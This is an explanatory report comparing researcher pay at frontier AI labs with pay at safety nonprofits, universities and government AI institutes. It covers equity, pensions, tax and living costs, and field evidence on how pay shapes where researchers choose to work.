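# Pay gaps between frontier AI labs and safety nonprofits, universities and government

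## What makes up pay at an AI lab, a nonprofit, a university and a government institute?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They pay researchers far more than the nonprofits, universities and government institutes that study and check those models, and most of the difference is in company shares. The gap matters for AI policy because testing a lab's newest model takes much the same skills as building it, so oversight bodies (outside organisations that test, audit or regulate the labs) recruit from the same small pool of people as the labs.

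The pay gap is hard to measure because "pay" means quite different things in a London job advertisement, a Californian company's accounts and a charity's tax return.

### Four kinds of employer

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. Those who work at a lab train the company's own models to refuse dangerous requests, study how those models work internally, and test new versions for hazardous abilities before release. They are a small part of the lab's staff. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had about 5,300 at the end of September 2026.

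A lab can have a public mission and still pay in shares. Anthropic's employees are among its stockholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI.

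Nonprofits in this field get most of their money from donations and grants. METR, in Berkeley, California, measures how long and how difficult a task an AI system can finish on its own. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, works on ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around its users' controls. At universities, professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students do slower and often more theoretical work, and they train many of the people other employers later hire. One such university group is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

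The best-known government employer is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test frontier models, some of them before release, and advise ministers and officials on the results. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce.

### The parts of a pay package

Base salary is fixed yearly cash pay, before bonuses, shares and benefits. A bonus is extra cash that an employer may pay every year for good work, or once to get somebody to join or stay. Most bonuses are small next to a salary, but CTech, an Israeli technology news site, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had given some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses of several million dollars.

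Equity means shares, or rights to shares, that a company gives its staff as pay, usually as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, called the exercise price, so it pays off only if the share rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share, for which they pay nothing except tax. Both normally vest, or become the employee's own, on a schedule, commonly over about four years. Someone who leaves early normally loses whatever has not vested.

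Total compensation is base salary plus bonuses plus the yearly value of the shares granted. That last item takes some arithmetic. Imagine a lab with one billion shares and a valuation of $40 billion, so that each share is worth $40. It hires a researcher on a base salary of $300,000 and grants 30,000 restricted stock units, worth $1.2 million that day, which vest in equal parts over four years. Each year 7,500 shares become the researcher's own. At the hiring price they are worth $300,000, and a recruiter would quote total compensation of $600,000 a year. But the grant fixes the number of shares and leaves their price free to move:

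| Lab's valuation | Share price | Value of the 7,500 shares vesting that year | Base salary plus shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $20 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| $40 billion | $40 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| $120 billion | $120 | $900,000 | $1,200,000 |

With options the swing is wider. If the researcher held options with an exercise price of $40, the year's 7,500 would be useless at a share price of $20, since nobody pays $40 for a $20 share. At $120 they would bring a gain of $600,000. (The table assumes that the lab issues no new shares. When it raises money by selling some, part of the higher valuation is simply the new investors' cash, and the share price rises by less than the valuation does.)

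Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). In its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, the company sold shares at $83 on November 19, 2026, so the average option had a gain of about $80 before tax. The shares opened at $111.50 that morning and closed at $97.17. A block of 7,500 shares would have been worth $622,500 at the offer price, $836,250 at the opening and $728,775 at the close.

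Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its staff may have no easy way to sell their shares. Many labs have therefore arranged tender offers, in which employees sell some of their vested shares to investors at a set price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described one such plan in February. Nine months later, Anthropic's IPO valued it at $1.5 trillion. Anyone who sold in the spring missed a large rise, but the price might as easily have fallen, and employees who could not sell had to bear that risk.

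A listing does not let employees sell all their shares at once either. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, explained that Anthropic's employees, founders aside, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and a further 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta can generally sell soon after vesting, because their shares are in companies that listed long ago.

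### What other employers offer in place of equity

Nonprofits, public universities and government departments have no owners, so they have no shares to give. They instead offer a mixture of deferred pay and working conditions, and only part of that mixture can be given a monetary value.

AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to employees' pensions, according to its *Careers* page. In the standard civil service scheme, this money helps fund an income that the state promises for life, whereas in most private plans it would build up in a personal account. Technical staff also receive a technical talent allowance for scarce skills. It is paid in cash with their monthly salary, but it doesn't count towards the pension contribution. On a hypothetical package of £60,000 base salary and £40,000 allowance, the contribution would be £17,382. If the whole £100,000 were base salary, it would be £28,970.

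Universities offer tenure, a permanent appointment that they can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Tenure lets professors spend years on an unfashionable question, or criticise a powerful company, without much fear of losing their job. But most university researchers do not have tenure. Doctoral students live on stipends, and postdoctoral contracts run out after a few years.

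Job security elsewhere depends on the contract. Permanent civil servants are hard to dismiss, but specialists on fixed-term government contracts have no such protection once their term ends. Nonprofit staff probably have the least security, since a programme can close if one large donor stops funding it.

Freedom to publish is harder to value, but many researchers care a lot about it. They keep the reputation they earn from published work when they change employers. Labs publish research, but the company decides what its researchers may release and has commercial secrets to protect. AISI advertises chances to publish, collaborate with outsiders and follow research ideas without pressure to serve a product. It also offers early access to unreleased models from more than one developer, whereas lab employees ordinarily see only their own employer's unreleased models and most academics see none.

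### Where pay figures come from

Job advertisements are the easiest source of pay data to find. California, home to both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires most employers to include a salary range in them, but not the value of any shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a lab. Many OpenAI roles start above $200,000 with equity on top, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. AISI's technical advertisements give the salary and allowance together, which is nearly everything except the pension. Comparing advertised pay at the two therefore understates the gap.

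US visa filings are firmer evidence because they are formal commitments about particular jobs. An employer that wants to bring in a skilled foreign worker on an H-1B visa must state the wage to the Department of Labor, which publishes the filings. But they too cover only salary, and only staff who need a visa. The job titles can also be vague. Several labs call nearly everyone on the technical side a "member of technical staff", so a filing under that title could be for a safety researcher or for an engineer who maintains the servers.

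The main source on pay at American nonprofits is Form 990, the public return that tax-exempt organisations file each year. It lists pay by name for directors, officers and the best-paid employees, so it is good evidence of what executive directors earn but weak evidence for early-career researchers. The figures are often a year or more old when they appear, which matters because this labour market changes quickly.

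Governments publish pay scales that list salary by grade, and many American states also publish what each employee of a public university earns. These figures are accurate but can leave out part of a person's pay. A grade table may omit a technical allowance, and a professor's published salary does not include consulting fees or pay from a part-time post at a lab.

Sites such as Levels.fyi, where employees enter their own pay anonymously, have the advantage of including equity. But contributors are self-selected and may not resemble their colleagues. Safety researchers are few, so a figure for them can be based on a handful of entries. As in the table above, two people with identical grants can also report very different totals if one uses the share price on the day of hiring and the other uses today's.

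### Averages from company accounts

Company accounts seem to be the most solid evidence on pay, and their figures are the most startling. Anthropic's employee compensation cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that this was $106,920 per employee a month. On that basis, the average employee seems to earn nearly $1.3 million a year.

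Most of that was stock-based compensation, which made up about $1.07 billion of the quarter's cost, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The remaining $630 million or so comes to about $40,000 per employee a month. Staff received less than this in cash, because it includes benefits and the employer's payroll taxes, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Business Insider*'s reporting.

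Stock-based compensation is an accounting cost. Accountants generally value a grant when the company makes it, then spread that value over the years in which the employee earns it. The company pays no cash, and later changes in the share price don't affect the figure. It can therefore overstate the cash employees have received and, after a steep rise in the share price, understate what their grants are worth. The recorded cost can also lag behind the grants. At the end of September, Anthropic had yet to record another $32.3 billion of restricted stock unit costs. At the third quarter's pace, recording them would take more than seven years. Such grants normally vest sooner, so the quarterly figure was probably too low.

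The comparable figure for OpenAI, an average of $1.5 million in stock-based compensation per employee in 2025, is less reliable because it comes from financial projections the company shared with investors, as Quartz noted, rather than from published accounts.

Larger averages still came out of Anthropic's IPO. Fore put employees' combined equity at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. This is a holding that built up over several years, so it should not stand next to anybody's yearly salary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gave further reasons for care. More than a billion of the underlying shares, worth about $85 billion at the offer price, belonged to restricted stock units that had not yet vested. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise their options, and then there is tax. (The sum also leaves out shares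 that staff already owned outright, which pulls the other way.)

A few very large holdings can also lift an average far above the median. Cameron cited an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If that is roughly right for a staff of 5,300, the median employee held about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average, and could sell only a tenth of it on the first day. The average also combines research scientists with lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, so it could well be too low for a senior safety researcher even though it is several times too high for the typical employee.

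## How large are the pay gaps?

A senior technical researcher at a frontier lab in London earns about twice the base salary of one at AISI, and roughly seven to twelve times as much once the lab's shares are included. The lab researcher earns about four times the base salary, and perhaps 14 to 24 times the total pay, of a counterpart at the European Union's AI Office or Britain's national AI research institute. METR, by contrast, now advertises salaries in Berkeley that are about as high as the labs', although it has no shares to offer.

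The base salaries behind these ratios are fairly solid. The share figures are much rougher, because they are averages over everybody a company employs.

### Base salaries in Europe

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, made the most direct comparison. Their article is about the EU's AI Act. Pay comes into it because the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has to enforce the Act's rules on the most capable models and struggles to hire people who can. They compared yearly base pay in three kinds of role:

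| Role | EU AI Office | AISI | Labs' European offices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior technical | $52,000–$109,000 | $126,000–$175,000 | $241,000–$422,000 |
| Policy | $52,000–$109,000 | $49,000–$74,000 | About $199,000–$290,000 |
| Legal | $52,000–$109,000 | $58,000–$101,000 | About $199,000–$290,000 |

Some technical roles at the labs exceeded $724,000, and none of the lab figures include equity.

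Gardhouse and colleagues used the Commission's official salary grades for the AI Office, and civil service pay bands and the salary ranges on AISI's careers website for AISI. The labs publish no pay scales, so the researchers built average salary bands for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google from employees' reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, using only those from European offices, mainly in London, Dublin and Munich. They converted all the figures to US dollars.

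The comparison sets official scales against anonymous self-reports, which could make the lab figures too high or too low. Combining three cities may also make the lab band a little low for London. But the top of one band is $175,000 and the bottom of the next is $241,000, so the figures could be off by a fair amount without the bands overlapping.

The AI Office's pay band, $52,000 to $109,000, is the same for engineers, policy officers and lawyers, presumably because the Commission pays by grade and not by profession. The bottom of such a wide band is probably for quite junior staff, so a senior engineer probably earns closer to $109,000 than $52,000. Even $109,000 is less than the lowest senior technical figure at AISI.

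AISI's range of $126,000 to $175,000 almost certainly includes the technical talent allowance as well as base salary, but it is the right figure for comparing cash pay.

The allowance AISI pays for scarce skills may also explain why its pay comes closest to the labs' for technical work. Comparing the middle of each band, labs pay 2.2 times as much as AISI for technical work, 3.1 times as much for legal work and 4.0 times as much for policy work. The gap with the AI Office is instead largest for technical staff, at 4.1 times compared with 3.0 times for legal and policy staff, because the labs pay engineers more than lawyers and the Commission does not.

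Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the AI Office cannot match private pay, but they criticize it for not matching pay at AISI, another public body hiring for much the same work.

Academic salaries in Britain are about as low as the AI Office's. In August 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a 12-month research engineer job at £45,505 to £51,241. The engineer would build AI agents to protect old industrial control systems from attack. The job included writing evaluation suites, running them on large computing clusters and analysing the failures, which sounds a lot like work at AISI. The institute was offering senior research associates £57,000 to £58,482, and its best-paid research vacancy with a published salary paid £82,500.

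Toulon's *The best-paid AI specialists might work in banks, not hedge funds* reports a recruiter's 2026 salary survey, in which London banks started AI investment analysts on £60,000 to £70,000 and paid those with two to four years' experience £70,000 to £85,000, plus a bonus. The jobs are not equivalent to AISI's, because these analysts apply AI agents to investment research and don't build or test the underlying models. At the exchange rate Toulon used, about $1.34 to the pound, AISI's senior technical band is roughly £94,000 to £131,000. AISI seems to pay well by London standards, the Turing Institute pays badly, and the labs pay far more than any of these employers.

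### Base salaries in the United States

Visa filings are the best source on cash pay at the labs' headquarters. PYMNTS's *AI Startups*, citing *Business Insider*, reports that in 2025 filings OpenAI offered base salaries of $200,000 to $530,000 to 29 technical staff, and Anthropic offered $300,000 to $690,000 to 14. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, offered $450,000 to $500,000 to four. These samples are tiny. The filings also predate the expensive recruiting drive that Meta began in mid-2025, so the figures may be low by now.

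Job advertisements fit the lower end of those ranges. Toulon took what he called a cursory look at OpenAI and Anthropic vacancies in San Francisco and found that salaries rarely fell below $200,000, regardless of job title or experience.

METR has raised its pay quickly to keep up. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues put its technical salaries at $200,000 to $340,000. A later METR advertisement offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with the possibility of much more for exceptional researchers. By mid-2026, the range was $285,548 to $503,116 in the advertisements for both *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and METR's research posts, *Member of Technical Staff*. The top of that range is nearly 50% higher than in *Regulating AI Agents*.

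METR's website describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and the evidence supports this. The bottom of its range is well above OpenAI's and a little below Anthropic's, and the top is below both. The lab figures are about a year older, which makes METR's pay look somewhat better by comparison. METR is probably near the top of what safety nonprofits pay, so its range is a poor guide to what the others pay.

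The law caps ordinary federal salaries, including those at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at just under $200,000 a year. A specialist at that cap would earn almost $90,000 less than the lowest salary METR advertises.

American professors' pay is harder to compare with lab pay, because a published university salary usually covers only the nine-month academic year. Suppose a computer science professor earns $180,000 for those nine months, or $20,000 a month. Two months of summer pay from research grants would add $40,000, and any consulting fees would be extra. Comparing the published $180,000 with a lab's 12-month salary would therefore overstate the gap by a good deal. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who do much of a university's research, earn far less than professors and have fewer ways to supplement their pay.

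### What shares add

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which is extraordinary even for a technology start-up. Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*, summarised the *Wall Street Journal* analysis behind the number, which compared OpenAI with 18 other technology companies in the year before each went public. OpenAI's average was seven times that of Google, the second highest, after adjusting for inflation, and 34 times the average for the whole group.

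Dividing $1.5 million by 34 gives about $44,000 a year, so a typical technology company just before its IPO gave its staff a modest supplement to their salaries. A nonprofit paying METR's salaries could easily have competed with that, but it cannot compete with the stock pay of a few AI companies in the past two or three years.

The average changes fast. Muppidi's *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* reports that even before Meta started recruiting OpenAI's researchers in 2025, OpenAI had told investors that its stock-based compensation had grown more than fivefold in a year. OpenAI then signalled that it would raise some employees' pay again in response to Meta's offers.

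The figure is also an average over an unusual workforce. Wilkins pointed out that OpenAI contracts out jobs such as cleaning and security, so those workers are probably missing from the calculation. Individual pay can also be far from the average. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no equity and a salary of about $76,000.

OpenAI's British subsidiary has to file accounts, so separate figures are available for London. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 employees. This included £168 million in share awards, or about £1.5 million per person, and £87.3 million in wages and salaries, or about £794,000 per person. The total of £2.3 million per person is about $3.1 million, twice the company-wide average for shares alone.

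The £794,000 average is a poor guide to typical base salary. It is more than $1 million, about double the highest OpenAI salary in the 2025 visa filings. The "wages and salaries" line in British accounts normally includes cash bonuses, and with only 110 employees, a few of OpenAI's multimillion-dollar bonuses would raise the average a lot.

These employees are also not all researchers. The subsidiary reported research and development costs of £117.8 million. Even if all of that went on staff, more than half of the £258 million staff bill was for other work. Ingham noted that the subsidiary also develops commercial business in the UK.

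Toulon gives a lower figure for OpenAI in London, $2 million per person. Share awards alone come to about $2.05 million per person, so Toulon's figure may leave out most of the cash pay.

Anthropic's accounts imply less. Its average employee cost of nearly $1.3 million a year consists of about $800,000 in stock-based compensation and $480,000 in cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes. The $480,000 is at least consistent with the visa filings, where Anthropic's base salaries started at $300,000.

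Offers that make headlines are of little use for measuring the pay gap. Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. PYMNTS reported that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called Altman dishonest for implying that everybody got such an offer. Kabir mentioned a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year, probably before most of it had vested.

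### Pay side by side

The table below collects these figures, with pounds converted at $1.34. "Same" in the last column means the employer grants no equity and pays at most small bonuses. Base salary figures exclude pensions.

| Employer and role | Basis and date | Base salary | Total compensation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, US technical staff | Visa filings, 2025; company accounts, 2026 | $300,000–$690,000 | About $1.3 million (average cost, all staff) |
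| OpenAI, US technical staff | Visa filings, 2025; investor figures, 2025 | $200,000–$530,000 | $1.5 million in shares, plus salary (average, all staff) |
| OpenAI, London, all staff | Subsidiary's accounts, 2025 | Not separable from bonuses | About $3.1 million (average cost) |
| Labs' European offices, senior technical | Gardhouse and colleagues, 2026 | $241,000–$422,000 | Base salary plus equity |
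| METR, researcher | Advertisement, mid-2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | Same |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Federal pay ceiling, 2026 | Up to just under $200,000 | Same |
| AISI, senior technical | Gardhouse and colleagues, 2026 | $126,000–$175,000, with allowance | Same |
| EU AI Office, senior technical | Gardhouse and colleagues, 2026 | $52,000–$109,000 | Same, plus any family or expatriate allowances |
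| Alan Turing Institute, senior research associate | Advertisement, August 2026 | $76,000–$78,000 | Same |

### One researcher, several employers

If paid at the middle of each range, the same senior researcher would earn a base salary of $331,500 at a lab in London (halfway between $241,000 and $422,000) and $150,500 at AISI. The lab salary is about 2.2 times the AISI salary.

Estimating the London researcher's total compensation requires a value for the lab's shares, and the company-wide averages at Anthropic and OpenAI provide a low and a high estimate. Adding Anthropic's average of about $800,000 a year brings the total to $1.13 million, or 7.5 times AISI's $150,500. Using OpenAI's average of $1.5 million instead brings it to $1.83 million, or 12.2 times AISI's figure.

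The fair comparison for the American employers is with an American lab. The midpoint of pay in the visa filings is $365,000 at OpenAI and $495,000 at Anthropic, which average $430,000.

| Employer | Researcher's pay | Lab's base salary is higher by | Lab's total is higher by (Anthropic's average equity) | Lab's total is higher by (OpenAI's average equity) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | $394,000 | 1.1 times | 3.1 times | 4.9 times |
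| US federal employee at the pay ceiling | Nearly $200,000 | About 2 times | About 6 times | About 10 times |
| AISI | $150,500 | 2.2 times | 7.5 times | 12.2 times |
| EU AI Office | $80,500 | 4.1 times | 14.1 times | 22.8 times |
| Alan Turing Institute | $77,400 | 4.3 times | 14.6 times | 23.7 times |

Shares account for most of the gap at each of these employers. METR has nearly closed the gap in base salary, but its researchers would still earn between a fifth and a third of what the lab's researchers earn in total.

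The higher estimate may be too low for London. If the researcher received £1.5 million in shares, the average for OpenAI's British staff in 2025, the lab's total pay would be almost 16 times AISI's.

### How far do pensions, tax and living costs change the ratio?

The best comparison is between a researcher at AISI and one at a London lab, because they live in the same city and face the same tax rules. The AISI researcher earns about £112,300. The lab researcher has a base salary of £247,400 and earns about £1.37 million in total, assuming equity equal to OpenAI's average.

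| Comparison of a London lab with AISI | Base salary | Total compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any adjustment | 2.2 times | 12.2 times |
| Adding employers' pension contributions | 2.1 times | 10.7 times |
| After income tax and National Insurance | 2.0 times | 10.1 times |
| After tax and £30,000 of living costs | 2.6 times | 16.3 times |

If £60,000 of the AISI researcher's package is base salary, the employer's pension contribution is £17,382. OpenAI's British staff costs, excluding wages and shares, come to a little under £3 million, or around £25,000 per employee, for pensions and other benefits. Adding these amounts to the two researchers' packages barely changes the ratio between them. The AISI pension guarantees an income for life, which a researcher might reasonably value above the employer's contribution, but even counting it at double that contribution would leave the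 lab's base package almost twice as large.

Tax narrows the gap more, because Britain taxes high earners at higher rates. At 2026–27 rates, the AISI researcher would keep about £73,200 of £112,300. The lab researcher would keep about £142,900 of the base salary, or about £736,000 of the total if the shares counted as ordinary income, as restricted stock units do when they vest.

Living costs, however, widen the relative gap, because rent, food and travel in London cost about the same whoever the employer is. If each researcher spends £30,000 a year on them, the one at AISI has £43,200 left and the one at the lab has £112,900, before selling any shares. A senior research associate at the Turing Institute, who takes home about £44,000, would have about £14,000 left, an eighth of what the lab researcher has. This matters most to people trying to buy a home or support a family, and much less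 to someone who already has savings.

EU officials pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and those who move to Brussels from abroad can get an allowance of 16% of basic salary. Even if the AI Office researcher received this allowance and paid no tax at all, the London lab researcher's take-home base salary would still be about twice as large. Lower prices in Brussels could narrow the gap further, so the true gap in cash pay is probably well below the 4.1 times in the earlier table. These differences in tax, allowances and prices do little to offset the value of the lab researcher's shares.

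### Seniority and the share price

Using midpoints affects the AISI ratio only modestly, since it is 1.9 when comparing the bottoms of the AISI and lab salary bands and 2.4 when comparing the tops. But these comparisons assume equivalent rank, which doesn't always hold. A mid-ranking lab researcher who joined AISI at the top of its band would take a base salary cut of less than half, from $331,500 to $175,000, while someone in one of the lab roles above $724,000 would lose three quarters.

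At a lab, the date someone joined can affect their wealth more than their rank does. Fore reported that Anthropic's IPO would make at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more each, while Cameron's outside estimate was about 600 people. Someone who joined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 might have the same job and salary as one of those early hires but a small fraction of the wealth. An AISI researcher on $150,500 would need more than 660 years to earn $100 million.

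Nobody can be sure what a year's shares will be worth. If the $1.5 million in OpenAI shares lost 80% of its value, the London lab researcher's total would fall to $631,500, which is still 4.2 times AISI pay. Recently, the price has risen. Fortune gave OpenAI's reported valuation as $830 billion in February 2026, and by October the company was reportedly seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Ingham. But in September Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, so its staff hold shares they can't freely sell, and a cautious person would count them at less than the official value.

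### Are safety researchers paid like other lab staff?

Technical staff at METR and AISI are employed to test and study AI risks, so their advertised pay ranges are, in effect, pay ranges for safety researchers. It is less clear whether the AI Office's pay grades can be read this way, because the same grades cover people who enforce the AI Act and people who promote AI research.

Among the common sources on pay at the labs, only job advertisements for named safety teams give figures specific to safety researchers, and those figures cover only base salary. The visa filings and company accounts do not separate safety researchers from other staff. Gardhouse and colleagues did not try to isolate safety staff at the labs either, and their pay band covers senior technical experts in general.

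The ratios above rest on the assumption that a lab pays its senior safety researchers about as much as its other senior technical staff. This is plausible for base salary, because safety teams need people who can train and analyze large models, and a lab that paid them much less would lose them to its own product teams or to a competitor. The assumption is less safe for equity. A lab may well give its largest grants to the few people it thinks can make its next model better than a rival's, and no public evidence shows how many of those grants go to safety staff. If few do, the company-wide averages overstate safety researchers' pay. Including non-research staff in those averages has the opposite effect.

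## How much does pay decide where AI safety researchers work?

Pay matters to AI safety researchers, but nobody has measured how much. Labs usually offer the most money, the most computing power and the newest models, so joining one doesn't show which of these a researcher wanted. Better evidence comes from other occupations, and it suggests that scientists will give up about a quarter of their pay for conditions they value. A pay cut of that size would cover the gap in base salary between METR and the labs, but would fall far short of the gap between AISI and the labs.

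### The wage discount

A wage discount is the pay a person gives up to work on something they value or under conditions they prefer. Suppose a researcher has offers of $400,000 from a lab and $300,000 from a nonprofit, and takes the nonprofit's offer. The discount is $100,000, or 25%, though they might have accepted a bigger one. Taking the lab's offer would reveal much less, because the researcher might have chosen it for the money or might have joined for the lab's computing power even at $250,000.

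The gaps measured above are 8% of the lab's base salary for METR and 55% for AISI. Including equity at Anthropic's average, they are 68% and 87% of the lab's pay. These gaps between jobs aren't quite the same as wage discounts, because some people at METR and AISI could have had the lab jobs but others probably couldn't.

For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) asked biologists with PhDs about all the job offers they had received, including the ones they had turned down, and compared the offers made to the same person. Jobs that let the scientist publish paid roughly a quarter less. The discount largely disappeared in comparisons across different people, which can happen because the best scientists tend to get offers that are better in every respect.

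Stern's sample of biologists was small, and employers that allow publishing may also appeal to scientists for other reasons. But if AI safety researchers resembled those biologists, someone with a base salary of $331,500 at a London lab would accept about $249,000 to move to an employer that allows publishing. That is still above $175,000, the top of AISI's senior technical band.

AISI can still hire without appealing to the average researcher, because it has a limited number of posts and can fill them with the people who have the strongest reasons to work there, as long as enough of them also have the skills. A lab's shares may also sway researchers less than their dollar value suggests, since an extra $800,000 matters less to someone who already has a comfortable salary.

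### Does higher pay put off committed people?

Low pay could help an oversight body if it kept out people who only wanted the money. Economists have tested this in field experiments that advertised the same public-service job on different terms in different places.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi randomised the salary that a Mexican federal programme advertised for community development agents in poor municipalities. Some of the 106 recruitment sites advertised 3,750 pesos a month and the others 5,000, a third more. The higher salary drew applicants who did better on an intelligence test, had earned more in earlier jobs, and scored at least as well on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. Candidates offered the higher salary were also about 15 percentage points more likely to accept. The study ended at hiring, so it can't show whether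 the applicants drawn by the higher salary did the job better.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that followed recruits into the job. Zambia was hiring for the new post of community health assistant, and the researchers randomised the recruitment posters across 48 districts. Some posters stressed service to the community and others stressed the chance of a career in the health service. The salary was the same, so the experiment tested the effect of career prospects, not pay. The career posters attracted applicants who were, on average, less concerned with helping others. But the people hired through them were more able than those hired through the service posters, and just as public-spirited. They also made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

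*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found the opposite in Uganda. It studied the hiring of village health promoters, who give health advice and earn money by selling medicines and other goods. Earnings in this work vary a lot, so the job advertisements could truthfully quote a low, middling or high figure, and Deserranno varied the figure between villages. The high figure attracted more applicants and made villages more likely to fill the vacancy. However, people who saw it thought the job did less good for the community, and the most socially motivated people, who also stayed longest and performed best, were less likely to apply.

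In both the Zambian and Ugandan experiments, the prospect of personal gain drew applicants who were less public-spirited. Both jobs were new, so people had to guess from an advertisement what they involved. The results differed at the hiring stage because Zambia's selection panels had enough good candidates to choose people who were both able and committed, while a Ugandan village had few candidates. In Mexico, the work was a more familiar kind of government job, so applicants had less reason to take a good salary as a sign that the job did little good.

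AI safety seems closer to the cases in Mexico and Zambia on these points. Most people who apply to METR or AISI know what the organisation does, and interviewers can ask about their motives and check their past work. A pay rise there would probably attract stronger candidates without driving committed ones away. METR, which has trouble filling its technical posts, appears to be counting on this.

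The experiments are much weaker evidence of how strongly the labs attract researchers. They compared better and worse terms for the same job, and the Mexican pay difference was only a third, far smaller than a factor of seven or twelve. Most of the workers also had modest incomes and few other options, whereas an experienced AI researcher has many.

Another difference is that many safety researchers plan to give away a large part of what they earn, which somewhat weakens the usual contrast between money and mission in this field. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), an Anthropic employee explained that the company matches donations of shares. It adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early employees give, on up to half their equity, and matches later employees' donations one-to-one on up to a quarter. An early employee who donates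 $1 million in shares directs $4 million to charity. For someone like that, high pay is part of the mission, and Deserranno's village promoters had nothing comparable.

### What researchers say, and where they go

There is little survey evidence on how pay affects where AI researchers work. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, but asked mainly about when AI would reach various abilities and how dangerous it might be. No study seems to have applied Stern's approach to safety researchers, which would mean collecting every job offer that a few hundred of them had received, along with the pay and computing budget attached to each.

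Retention rates offer indirect evidence. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of employees hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one.

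At the time, some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. The company reportedly offered retention bonuses of over $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop people leaving for a start-up run by one of its co-founders. In its report, SignalFire attributed Anthropic's appeal partly to autonomy and open intellectual debate, and Nolan added Anthropic's commitment to safety and the popularity of its models.

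These figures don't prove that mission matters more to researchers than money. Anthropic offered higher base salaries than OpenAI in the 2025 visa filings, and its employees had good reason to expect their shares to rise. DeepMind's contracts may have helped its retention rate, since they reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months after leaving. The figures also cover engineers in general and predate Meta's recruiting drive. Above all, they describe moves between labs, and a researcher who prefers Anthropic to OpenAI may still have no interest in working for the British government.

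Motives are clearer in individual accounts. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic in late 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, a job only Anthropic can offer. Carlsmith also wanted to see firsthand how a lab makes decisions, after years of writing about it from outside, and to work with the people most likely to put safety ideas into practice.

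Those are the reasons in the essay itself. When a reader asked in the comments why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting equity, Carlsmith replied that it was too much money to turn down casually, partly because of what donating it could achieve, but also for security, freedom to choose later jobs, help for family and perhaps the cost of raising children.

Few people volunteer that pay influenced where they work, so public explanations probably understate its role. Joe Benton didn't mention pay when he explained why he left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that the public cannot expect politicians to restrain AI development while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, and that somebody has to show independent checks are possible. There is no reason to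 doubt this explanation, but METR pays almost as much in base salary as the labs do, and he might have found it harder to act on the same conviction on an AISI salary.

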